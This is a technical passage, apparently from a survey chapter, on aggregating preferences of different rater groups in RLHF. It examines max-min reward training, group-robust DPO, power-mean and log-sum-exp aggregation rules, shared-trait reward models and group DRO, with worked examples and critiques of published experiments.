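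Even then, one comparison per person is not enough for a rule that accounts for inequality, such as average utility minus a penalty for its spread. Labels split 50:50 whether everyone is indifferent or half the population strongly prefers one response and half the other. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons from each person can separate such cases. If everyone were asked the same question twice, indifferent people would repeat their answer about half the time, while people with strong preferences would nearly always repeat it. A single question that also asks whether the preference is strong can work too, and Chidambaram and colleagues show that one choice among three responses is enough under a linear reward model.

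Knowing each rater's group helps with part of this problem. If the split is between groups, fitting each group separately reveals it, even with one label per person. If the split is within a group, as it might be in D, developers need several labels from the same rater and a record of who gave them. PRISM has both, with an average of about 41 pairs per rater.

Halpern and colleagues mention that response times might also indicate how strong a preference is. Asking for ratings from 0 to 100 seems simpler, but people use such scales differently. *PEBS* (2026), a method for calibrating reward models, therefore adjusts for each rater's use of the scale. Such adjustments can remove real dissatisfaction along with differences in habit. If raters in one country give an assistant an average of 60 and those in another give it 75, we cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the assistant serves the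 first country worse or its raters are stricter.

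## Max-min training with a separate reward model for each group

A max-min rule needs every group's score for every response the assistant might give, including those nobody has labelled. The most direct way to get these scores is to fit a separate reward model to each group's labels. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) built a training method on this idea, and later papers often extend it or compare their methods with it.

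### The algorithm

The method looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \Big[\min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big],$$

where $r_g$ is group $g$'s reward model. Training has four steps:

1. Fit a reward model to each group's labels with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
2. Let the current policy answer a batch of prompts, score the answers with every reward model, and average each group's scores.
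3. Find the group with the lowest average and update the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for drift from the starting model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

If nobody has recorded the raters' groups, an extra procedure infers them by clustering raters with similar labels.

A group's size affects only how accurate its reward model is, so after the first step a group of 50 raters counts as much as a group of 800. The group whose reward the updates aim to raise can change during training, because improving the policy for B may make it worse for A until A has the lowest reward.

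If training reaches the optimum, the result is the policy that ordinary training would produce from a weighted average of the groups' rewards:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\textstyle\sum_g \lambda_g\, r_g(x,y)\Big).$$

The weights $\lambda_g$ add up to one, and only groups tied for the lowest reward can have positive weight. Max-min training therefore still weights the groups, but the rewards determine the weights. In an extreme case, one group has the lowest reward even under the policy trained for it alone, so it gets all the weight and the other groups' labels are irrelevant. This could happen because the group is hard to satisfy, or only because the arbitrary constant in its reward model is low, since the published algorithm compares raw rewards.

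One advantage of max-min training over pooled training is that developers have to state how they combine the groups. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about MaxMin-RLHF and several other methods, but adds that some of their links to social choice theory are not yet settled practice.

### How much a single reward model can miss

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a theorem about pooled training. It concerns the alignment gap, which is how much reward a group loses, after the drift penalty, by getting the pooled policy instead of one trained for that group alone. Following their proof, the gap for group $u$ is at least a constant times

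$$\frac{\epsilon^2\,(1-\eta_u)^2}{\beta^2},$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the labels and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive it is. To calculate $\epsilon$, take another group $j$ as a reference point. Find the distance between $u$'s preference probabilities and $j$'s, then subtract the largest distance between $j$ and any of the remaining groups. The result applies when $\epsilon$ is positive. The constant depends on the features the reward model uses.

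The published theorem has $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$, but the preceding step of the proof squares this quantity. Because the quantity is less than one, squaring it makes it smaller, and the correct bound is weaker. The proof also drops the terms that make each policy's probabilities add up to one, so the constant is unreliable. The theorem is more useful for showing what the gap depends on than for calculating its size.

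In the 90:10 example from the start, group A prefers $y_1$ with probability 0.9 and group B with probability 0.2. With only two groups there is nothing to subtract, so $\epsilon$ is the full difference of 0.7 for both. Multiplying by $1-\eta_u$ gives $0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.63$ for B and $0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07$ for A, which are the distances from each group's probability to the pooled value of 0.83. After squaring, B's bound is 81 times A's. A group loses most when it is small and its preferences are unusual, and a small $\beta$ makes this worse because the policy then magnifies the pooled rewards.

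The bound is less informative with three groups. Support for R1 was 0.80 in A, 0.40 in B and 0.20 in C, and the pooled figure was 0.71. For C, with A as the reference group, $\epsilon$ is $0.60 - 0.40 = 0.20$, and multiplying by $1-\eta_u$ gives a bound of 0.19. C's actual distance from the pooled figure is 0.51. The theorem gives no bound for B, because B is not the furthest group from either A or C, even though B's support is 0.31 below the pooled figure.

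Chakraborty and colleagues call this theorem an impossibility result for training with a single reward. But the gap is between a shared policy and one for a single group, and when groups disagree, any shared policy, including the max-min policy, leaves some group with such a gap. The theorem explains why pooled training serves small, distinctive groups badly, but it doesn't show that max-min is the right remedy.

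### Experiments with simulated raters

The first experiment trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue film reviews. In the labels, an 80% majority preferred positive reviews and a 20% minority preferred short ones. Pooled training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy test because the two preferences are compatible.

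The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels in place of human raters, following a written instruction for each group. In the first of three preference sets, one group preferred answers that a primary-school pupil could understand, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. The researchers varied the ratio of raters between the two groups and measured how often a single pooled reward model predicted each group's labels.

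| Ratio of raters | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

An accuracy below 0.5 means that the model ranks most of the minority's pairs incorrectly. The minority's accuracy falls by 0.216 between 1:1 and 2:1, but by only another 0.068 between 2:1 and 10:1. This makes sense if the two groups have firm and opposite preferences, because even a modest majority then decides which response ranks higher. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also found that a single averaged reward served minority groups worse, again with controlled data that may not resemble real labels.

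Next, the researchers trained policies and asked GPT-4 how often each group would prefer the policies' answers to those of the original Tulu model. The second preference set contrasted concise with detailed answers, and the third contrasted friendly with unfriendly ones. The figures are percentages, and where the ratio is uneven, the second group in each pair is the minority.

| Training | Simple | Expert | Concise | Detailed | Friendly | Unfriendly |
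|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

Max-min beats the 10:1 models by 10 to 15 points for the minority and does slightly better for the majority. But the comparison changes the data as well as the rule. Chakraborty and colleagues describe fitting the two reward models to 60 simulated raters divided evenly between the groups, so the max-min policy was trained without a shortage of minority labels.

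The 1:1 row is a fairer comparison because pooling is close to the equal-weight rule when both groups supply equally many labels. The row therefore shows roughly what max-min adds to equal weights. Max-min raises the win rate of the lower-scoring group by 5.5 points in the first set, 0.8 in the second and 2.9 in the third. But the test used only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 7 points, and GPT-4 was both the rater and the judge. The experiment is good evidence that a heavily outnumbered group does badly under pooling, but weak evidence that max-min is better than equal weights.

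### Minimum of averages or average of minimums

MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's reward over many answers and then takes the minimum. One could instead take the minimum for each response first and then average:

$$\min_g\, \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_g\, r_g(x,y)\big].$$

The two formulas look alike but can lead to very different assistants. Suppose three responses give groups A and B the rewards below.

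| Response | A | B | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $y_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $y_3$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Without a drift penalty, the first formula gives $y_1$ half the time and $y_2$ half the time, so both groups average 0.5. The second formula sees only the last column and always gives $y_3$, so both groups get 0.4. The drift penalty softens the contrast without removing it. If the starting model gives all three responses equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the two policies are:

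| Objective | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | Average reward of each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of averages | 42% | 42% | 16% | 0.48 |
| Average of minimums | 2% | 2% | 96% | 0.40 |

Both groups have a higher average reward under the first objective, but someone who asks a single question has a 42% chance of getting an answer that is worth nothing to them. Taking turns seems fine for matters of style. It is much less attractive for medical advice or a description of someone's religion, where one bad answer can do harm that a later good one doesn't undo.

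Averaging first also lets a group's gains on some prompts make up for its losses on others. Group C could get poor answers about its religious practices as long as its answers about recipes and travel are good enough. A middle option would average each group's reward over the responses to a prompt, then take the minimum across groups for that prompt. In the example, the policy would still alternate between $y_1$ and $y_2$, but gains on recipes could no longer offset losses on religion.

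The response-by-response version, which takes the minimum for each response, requires the reward models' constants to be comparable across groups on every prompt. When each group's rewards are averaged first, only the group's average constant matters, so developers have to fix one number per group.

In practice, small batches can reduce the difference between the two versions. MaxMin-RLHF finds the worst-off group from the policy's answers to a batch of prompts. If the batch contained a single answer, each group's average would be its reward for that answer, and the method would become the response-by-response version. Small batches therefore push training towards responses like $y_3$, even if the developer meant to use the minimum of averages.

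### Rules between the average and the minimum

The weighting formula from Konya and colleagues is one compromise between the average and the minimum, and researchers have proposed others for rewards. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use a family of rules with one parameter, written here as $t$:

$$F_t(r_1,\dots,r_G) = \frac{1}{t}\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} e^{\,t\, r_g}\Big).$$

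At $t=0$ the formula becomes the average. It approaches the lowest reward as $t$ falls towards minus infinity and the highest as $t$ rises towards infinity. Park and colleagues derived the family from six axioms of social choice theory and applied it to individual raters, but it works the same way for groups. In the example above, $y_3$ scores 0.4 at every $t$ because both groups give it the same reward. $y_1$ and $y_2$ each score 0.50 at $t=0$, 0.38 at $t=-1$ and 0.14 at $t=-5$. The choice switches to $y_3$ at about $t=-0.82$.

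Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use a different family, the power mean:

$$M_p(r_1,\dots,r_G) = \Big(\sum_g a_g\, r_g^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1,$$

with weights $a_g$ that add up to one. At $p=1$ it is the weighted average, and it approaches the minimum as $p$ falls towards minus infinity. As $p$ approaches zero it becomes the geometric mean, which with equal weights ranks responses in the same order as the product rule Polis uses.

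The two families respond differently to arbitrary features of the rewards. Adding the same constant to every group's rewards leaves the ranking under $F_t$ unchanged, but rescaling them can change it. At $t=-0.5$, $y_1$ scores 0.44 and $y_3$ scores 0.40. If every reward doubles, $y_1$ scores 0.76 and $y_3$ scores 0.80, so $y_3$ ranks higher. Rewards grow when raters become more consistent, so a value of $t$ chosen for one dataset may have a different effect on another.

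The power mean has the opposite weakness. Doubling every reward doesn't affect the ranking, but adding a constant can. With equal weights and $p=0$, $y_3$ beats $y_1$ by 0.4 to 0. Adding 1 to every reward gives $y_1$ a score of $\sqrt{2 \times 1} = 1.41$ and $y_3$ a score of 1.40, so $y_1$ wins. This is a problem for Bradley-Terry rewards, because their additive constants are arbitrary. Xiong and Singh assume that every reward model gives some known policy the same average score $C$. This fixes the constants relative to each other, but the ranking can still depend on $C$, as the example shows.

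Their main contribution is a training method that needs less computation. They mostly consider objectives such as safety and helpfulness, which different groups may weight differently, and treat one reward model per group as a special case. A developer sets a target, such as a power mean of at least $c$. In each round, the algorithm finds the nearest set of average rewards that meets the target and uses the direction towards it to set each reward model's weight for the next round. Because the method applies the power mean to average rewards, its limiting case corresponds to MaxMin-RLHF rather than to the response-by-response minimum.

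There is also a shortcut for finding the best policy for a given set of weights. If $\pi_g$ is the policy trained for group $g$ alone, the best policy for weights $\lambda_g$ is proportional to

$$\prod_g \pi_g(y \mid x)^{\lambda_g}.$$

A developer who has trained one policy per group can therefore try many compromises between average and minimum with almost no further training, but the assistant has to run every group's policy whenever it writes an answer.

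*RVPO* (2026) applies a soft minimum to several reward signals for the same response during reinforcement learning. These signals don't represent groups of raters, so its results provide little evidence about fairness between people.

### Groups with few labels

Small groups, which max-min training is meant to protect, usually have the least accurate reward models. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with different minority shares. As the minority's share shrank, its score fell further below what perfect knowledge of its preferences would have achieved. The minority needed about 20% of the labels to come close to parity with the majority.

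Their remedy is to let the groups share part of the reward model. Suppose the model describes a response by $d$ numerical features $\phi(x,y)$. Separate reward models estimate $d$ coefficients for each group from that group's labels alone. SharedRep-RLHF instead assumes that

$$r_g(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^{\top} B\, w_g ,$$

where $B$ is a matrix that turns the features into a small number $K$ of shared traits, and $w_g$ says how much group $g$ cares about each trait. All labels help to estimate $B$, and only $K$ weights are specific to the group. If everybody likes accurate answers but only one group likes long ones, the majority's labels can teach the model what accuracy looks like.

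Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the total number of labels, while the bound for a separate model shrinks with the square root of the group's own number. For a group with 5% of the labels, this makes their bound smaller by a factor of about 4.5. That looks too optimistic for very small groups, because the weights $w_g$ still have to be estimated from the group's own labels. Like shrinkage, the approach works well when groups have a lot in common but can hide a preference that doesn't fit the shared traits.

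The researchers tested both methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted short ones, while the minority mostly wanted positive ones but also valued brevity. For the mathematics problems, both groups cared somewhat about correct answers, but the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations in a Socratic style. The table gives the minority's average score.

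| Minority share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

With perfect knowledge of the groups' rewards, max-min training scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. Sharing traits helped at every minority share on reviews, but on mathematics it helped only up to a 10% share and did worse than separate models above that. These results are what one would expect if sharing helps a group with very few labels but holds back a group that has enough of its own.

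The mathematics results are erratic, though. Separate models scored lower with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, although more data should not lower scores. The reported margins of about 0.003 therefore probably leave out most of the variation between training runs. The raters were again simulated, and the designers built a shared preference into both tasks. The main results also omit the majority's scores, so they don't show how the minority's gains affected the majority.

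Max-min training needs additional data to identify the worst-off group. In Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis, the number of labels that guarantees a near-optimal policy can grow with the inverse fourth power of the gap between the worst-off group and the next, so halving the gap can multiply that number by 16. They measure the gap by how evenly each group's own best policy spreads its probability over responses, and argue that the group with the most even spread has the lowest reward. That can't be true in general, because adding a constant to a group's rewards changes how well off it appears but not its best policy. The practical problem may also be milder than the formula suggests, because training for the wrong group does little harm when the two groups have nearly the same reward.

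### A comparison when groups keep their own labels

With separate reward models, groups don't have to hand over their labels. In the federated set-up that Srewa and colleagues used in December 2025, a central server trained the policy and sent the policy's answers to the groups. Each group scored them with its own preference predictor and returned only the scores. The server then combined the scores into one reward per question, using their average, minimum or maximum, or an adaptive rule.

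The adaptive rule keeps a running average $h_g$ of each group's reward and gives the group a weight proportional to $e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}$. A group whose running average is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. When the groups' rewards are already similar, the rule switches to a plain average. In the 2025 study, this happened whenever the standard deviation between groups was less than about a third of the mean. On the task of predicting each country's answers, the starting model already met this condition under the main reward measures. The adaptive rule was therefore the same as the plain average, which helps explain why the results were so similar.

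The rules differed more when the model had to rank four survey answers by popularity. The researchers trained with three kinds of reward, which were a position score, a rank correlation, and a reward for getting the whole order right. The table shows the position score for every version. This score gives 40% of the credit for placing the most popular answer correctly, then 30%, 20% and 10% for the next three.

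| Reward used in training | Measure | Minimum | Average | Maximum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position score | Mean over countries | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| | Lowest country | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Rank correlation | Mean over countries | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| | Lowest country | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Whole order right | Mean over countries | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
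| | Lowest country | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The minimum rule raised the lowest country's score above the average rule's in only one of the three versions, by 0.01. In all three, the lowest country scored worse under the minimum rule than under the maximum rule, even though the maximum rule rewards the model only for pleasing the country that already likes the answer most. The most likely explanation is that these countries mostly agree, so each rule trains the model toward similar answers, and the remaining differences come largely from chance or from how easy each reward is to learn. The paper's discussion section gives the adaptive rule's lowest-country score in the first version as 0.61, but the results list 0.61 as its mean and 0.45 as its lowest score.

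Srewa and colleagues repeated the ranking task in the 2026 follow-up, whose American groups included Protestants, Republicans and people without a high-school diploma. The lowest group's score was higher under the minimum rule than under the average rule every time. The table gives that score for every combination except Gemma's country results, which appeared earlier.

| Groups | Model | Before reinforcement learning | Minimum | Average | Adaptive |
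|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.450 | 0.431 | 0.417 | 0.487 |
| | Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.351 | 0.409 | 0.353 | 0.429 |
| American groups | Gemma 2, 2B | 0.318 | 0.312 | 0.309 | 0.315 |
| | Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.253 | 0.294 | 0.270 | 0.285 |
| | Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.239 | 0.237 | 0.210 | 0.230 |

In three of the five rows, however, the lowest score after training with the minimum rule was below its starting value. The minimum rule was also not reliably better than the average at predicting answer shares. For the American groups, Gemma's lowest score was slightly higher with the minimum rule than with the average (0.828 against 0.823), but Llama's was lower (0.811 against 0.824).

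Part of the reason may be a mismatch between training and testing. Both studies took the minimum for each question during training, but in testing they averaged each group's scores over all questions and then took the lowest average. A model can improve on the first measure while doing worse on the second, just as always giving $y_3$ lowers both groups' averages from 0.5 to 0.4. The minimum rule also uses only one group's score per question, so errors in that group's predictor matter more. A fair test of MaxMin-RLHF would average before taking the minimum during training.

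If groups report their own scores, a group can also gain influence under both the minimum and the adaptive rules by understating its satisfaction. Park and colleagues design charges that make honesty the best strategy for raters whose feedback assigns probabilities to answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) looks for rules that nobody can manipulate, and its main example is random dictatorship, in which one participant drawn at random decides. In the earlier example, random dictatorship with one representative from each group would give $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each, the same as the minimum of averages without a drift penalty.

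### Policies that know the user's group

In that example, a shared policy can't give both groups more than 0.5. If the assistant knows who is asking, it can give A $y_1$ and B $y_2$, and both get 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for this case that learns from one comparison per user. But people belong to several groups at once. A woman over 65 in Chile can get only one answer, even if women, older people and Chileans would each prefer a different one on average. Training a separate policy for every combination of $K$ groups could require $2^K$ policies, most with very little data.

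Their method keeps a distribution over responses for each group and combines the distributions of all the groups a user belongs to. The goal is a policy that no fixed distribution would beat by much when comparisons are averaged over the members of any one group. As the number of comparisons grows, each group gets the worst-case guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for a whole population, measured against its own best fixed distribution. The guarantee is much stronger when a group's members share a favourite response. A small group still needs enough members in the sample, so a group with 1% of the population requires about ten times as many total comparisons as one with 10%.

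Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. On average, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that gave everyone the same distribution. At those distortions, the group gets roughly 93% and 78% of the utility of its best fixed distribution. The other methods they tested also ignored groups, so the improvement may come mostly from serving different coffees to different people. The assistant also has to know a user's groups whenever it answers, so the method doesn't help when everyone has to share one policy.

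## Max-min training by reweighting each group's loss

DPO trains on labels without a reward model, so developers can also apply a max-min rule directly to its loss. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do this by shifting weight towards the groups whose labels the model predicts worst. Their objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{g}\; L_g(\pi) \;=\; \min_{\pi}\,\max_{q}\; \sum_g q_g\, L_g(\pi),$$

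where $L_g$ is the average DPO loss on group $g$'s labels, and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to one. The two sides are equal because a weighted average of several losses is highest when all the weight is on the largest.

The method's abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used reinforcement-learning method described in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026). In that method, a "group" is a set of responses sampled from the current policy, not a group of people.

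### One step of the algorithm

Let $m$ be the total number of labels and $m_g$ the number from group $g$. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a group with probability $m_g/m$, then draw one of its labels.
2. Calculate the loss $\ell$ on that label and multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta\, \ell\, m/m_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
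4. Take a gradient step that reduces $\ell$, scaled by $q_g\, m/m_g$.

Suppose group A supplies 80% of the labels and group B 20%, so $m/m_g$ is 1.25 for A and 5 for B. Both weights start at 0.5, and $\eta$ is 0.1. The first loss is 0.693, the DPO loss for any label before training begins, and the other two are invented.

| Draw | Group | Loss | Group's weight multiplied by | New weights of A and B | Gradient multiplied by |
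|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.693 | 1.09 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.65 |
| 2 | B | 0.90 | 1.57 | 0.41, 0.59 | 2.95 |
| 3 | A | 0.50 | 1.06 | 0.43, 0.57 | 0.53 |

The single draw from B changes the weights more than the two draws from A combined, mainly because of the factor of 5. Over many draws, the group sizes cancel out because A is drawn four times as often. If the losses stayed at 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, B's weight relative to A's would grow by a factor of 1.22 every five draws on average. Starting from equal weights, B would have 88% of the total after 50 draws.

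Each weight depends on the group's losses over all past draws. The adaptive rule from Srewa and colleagues uses a running average instead, so old results gradually stop counting. Neither method first averages each rater's losses, so one rater with many labels can still dominate a group's loss.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that the worst group's loss approaches its lowest possible value if training changes only the model's last layer. The remaining error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so halving it takes about four times as many steps. The guarantee is weaker when the smallest group supplies a smaller share of the labels.

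### With and without the group's name

Ramesh and colleagues also put the group's name in the prompt, so the model can give A's favourite response to A and B's favourite to B, and the groups don't need to compromise. They prove that, with names in the prompts and no limit on what the policy can represent, ordinary training would find the policy with the highest worst-group reward after the drift penalty. This holds because no two groups share a prompt, so one policy can be optimal for all of them.

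The method therefore equalises how well the model predicts each group's labels. This is still useful because real models have limited capacity, data and training time, so the weights affect which predictions improve most. MaxMin-RLHF instead aims to find one policy that every group can share.

The 90:10 example from the start shows the difference. Group A prefers $y_1$ with probability 0.9 and group B with probability 0.2.

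| Training | Predicted probability of preferring $y_1$ | Loss in A | Loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, no names | 0.83 | 0.345 | 1.455 |
| Equal weights, no names | 0.55 | 0.618 | 0.758 |
| Lowest maximum loss, no names | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Names in the prompt, any positive weights | 0.90 for A, 0.20 for B | 0.325 | 0.500 |

When the model is given group names, the weights do not change the ideal solution. Without names, max-min gives a prediction of exactly 0.50 whenever two groups lean opposite ways on a pair, because their losses are equal only at 0.50. In DPO, a prediction of 0.50 means that training has left the ratio of the two responses' probabilities the same as in the starting model. If both groups lean the same way, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for example, the prediction is 0.6, which is what the more divided group would get if the model trained on its labels alone.

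With many prompts, the result is less extreme. Each group's loss is an average over its prompts, so the model can favor A on one prompt and B on another. But in a shared assistant, removing the names still means that this method tends strongly to leave disputed answers as they were.

### Tests on simulated groups

Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on simulated choices among eight actions, with two groups and 300 labels. They used both DPO and identity preference optimisation (IPO), a related method that trains the policy's score gap towards a fixed target. When each pair has only one label, DPO can keep widening the gap without limit, which IPO is meant to prevent. For each loss they compared plain training, equal group weights and the robust method, over 20 runs.

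The groups differed in three ways:

- **Size.** One group supplied 80% of the labels and the other 20%.
- **Difficulty.** The groups were equally large, but one compared very different actions and the other compared similar ones, which are harder to rank.
- **Both.** The groups differed in size and difficulty.

In the main set-up, the robust method had the lowest worst-group loss in all three cases. Its lead over equal weights was small when the groups differed only in size, since equal weights already correct for size. When the groups were equally large, using equal weights was the same as plain training. The robust method's advantage was clearest when the groups differed in difficulty.

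However, the two groups in the main set-up don't disagree. According to the published formulas, each action gives both groups the same reward. The only difference is the order in which the model receives each group's features, so one set of coefficients cannot fit both. The set-up therefore tests whether the algorithm can balance two prediction tasks.

A second set-up in the appendix is closer to the problem of a shared assistant, because the groups have different rewards and the features don't reveal which group is asking. When the groups differed only in size, robust IPO exactly matched equal weights and robust DPO did slightly better than them. When difficulty differed, robust DPO chose the best actions for the worst-off group. Robust IPO lowered the worst group's loss but chose worse actions than plain IPO, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A lower worst-group loss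 therefore doesn't guarantee better answers for the worst-off group.

### Five countries in a global opinion survey

The test on real opinions used Gemma-2B, a small language model, and multiple-choice questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey results. The groups were Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, and the number of questions per country ranged from 309 for China to 712 for Japan. For each question, the country's most popular answer was labeled as preferred and another answer, chosen at random, as rejected.

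Over five runs, robust IPO had a lower loss in the worst country than plain IPO and ranked more of that country's answer pairs correctly. It also narrowed the gap between countries. The weights moved towards the second and fifth countries, which the model had predicted worst before this stage of training. These are Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the order of the paper's list. Japan has the most data of the five, so the method may have been helping a country whose answers were hard to predict rather than one with few labels.

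Ramesh and colleagues compared the robust method only with plain IPO, so the experiment doesn't show whether equal weights would have done as well. The tuning also favoured the robust method on this measure, because they lowered its learning rate when the worst country's loss stopped improving, but lowered plain IPO's when the average loss stopped improving. The test sets were small, with 10% of each country's questions, or about 31 for China.

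Keeping only each country's most popular answer removes disagreement within the country, just as keeping only the majority's verdict on a pair removes disagreement among labelers. Every prompt also named the country, so the model could give a different answer for each one. The experiment is reasonable evidence that reweighting can even out predictions across countries, but it is of little use for choosing one answer for all five.

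### Between the worst group and the average

Ramesh and colleagues say that their method offers no significant advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn. It also requires known groups, and improving the worst group often makes the average or the best group worse. To limit that cost, they suggest mixing the two objectives:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g a_g L_g(\pi) + \chi \max_g L_g(\pi).$$

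The fixed weights $a_g$ can be equal or proportional to population. With equal weights, $\chi = 0$ gives the equal-weight rule and $\chi = 1$ gives the full robust method. A value in between guarantees every group a minimum total weight, which is 10% with five groups and $\chi = 0.5$.

In simulations with six values of $\chi$ from 0 to 1, higher values lowered the worst group's loss and raised the average loss. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work. The entire effect of $\chi$ can occur at low values. In the 90:10 example without names, raising $\chi$ from 0 to about 0.14 lowers the prediction from 0.55 to 0.50, and raising it further changes nothing.

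### Distributionally robust optimisation

The method adapts distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), an older approach that trains a model for the worst case in a set of possible data distributions. In the group version, the set contains every mixture of the groups, and the worst mixture is always a single group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the algorithm that Ramesh and colleagues adapted. An earlier version trained only on the worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found that raising group weights gradually was more stable. Their models did not receive the group's name.

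Other versions do not need groups. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) trains models to handle shifts in preferences between the training data and actual users. DRO methods of this kind usually allow any distribution within some distance of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues warn that this range of distributions can include implausible cases and make the model too cautious. *TPO* (2026) proposes a hierarchical version intended to cover differences between user populations and between deployment environments.

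### When the weights stop mattering

Reweighting has a well-known weakness in large models. If a model fits every training label almost perfectly, even the highest group training loss is close to zero. The model is then nearly optimal for any set of weights, even if it does badly on new examples from one group.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights mattered early in training but their effect faded. After enough passes through the data, most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256 gave results indistinguishable from unweighted training. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained the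 finding formally, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reached broadly the same conclusion in new experiments.

Sagawa and colleagues showed how much this matters for group DRO on three tasks. Two used images and involved identifying hair colour in celebrity photographs (CelebA) and telling waterbirds from landbirds (Waterbirds). The third involved judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI). Some groups were tiny, such as waterbirds on land, which appeared in only 56 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images. The table gives accuracy on new examples from the worst group.

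| Task | Training | Plain | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Until the model fits the data | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| | Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Until the model fits the data | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| | Strong L2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Until the model fits the data | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

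On CelebA and MultiNLI, group DRO made almost no difference when the model fitted all its training data. Stopping early or penalising large parameters prevented a perfect fit, so the model made some errors, and the group weights then affected which group they fell on. Plain training mostly did worse for the smallest groups under these limits, so regularisation alone was not enough. A stronger L2 penalty did not help on MultiNLI.

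Unlike the five-country test, these experiments also compare group DRO with equal weights. With each method tuned for its worst group, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 91.4% on Waterbirds, against 88.0% for equal weights, and 88.9% against 83.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI it was 77.7% against 64.8%, and equal weights did slightly worse than plain training. This is good evidence that adaptive weights can beat equal ones when some groups are harder to learn. But these tasks have correct answers, so improving accuracy for the worst group doesn't have to make another group worse off.

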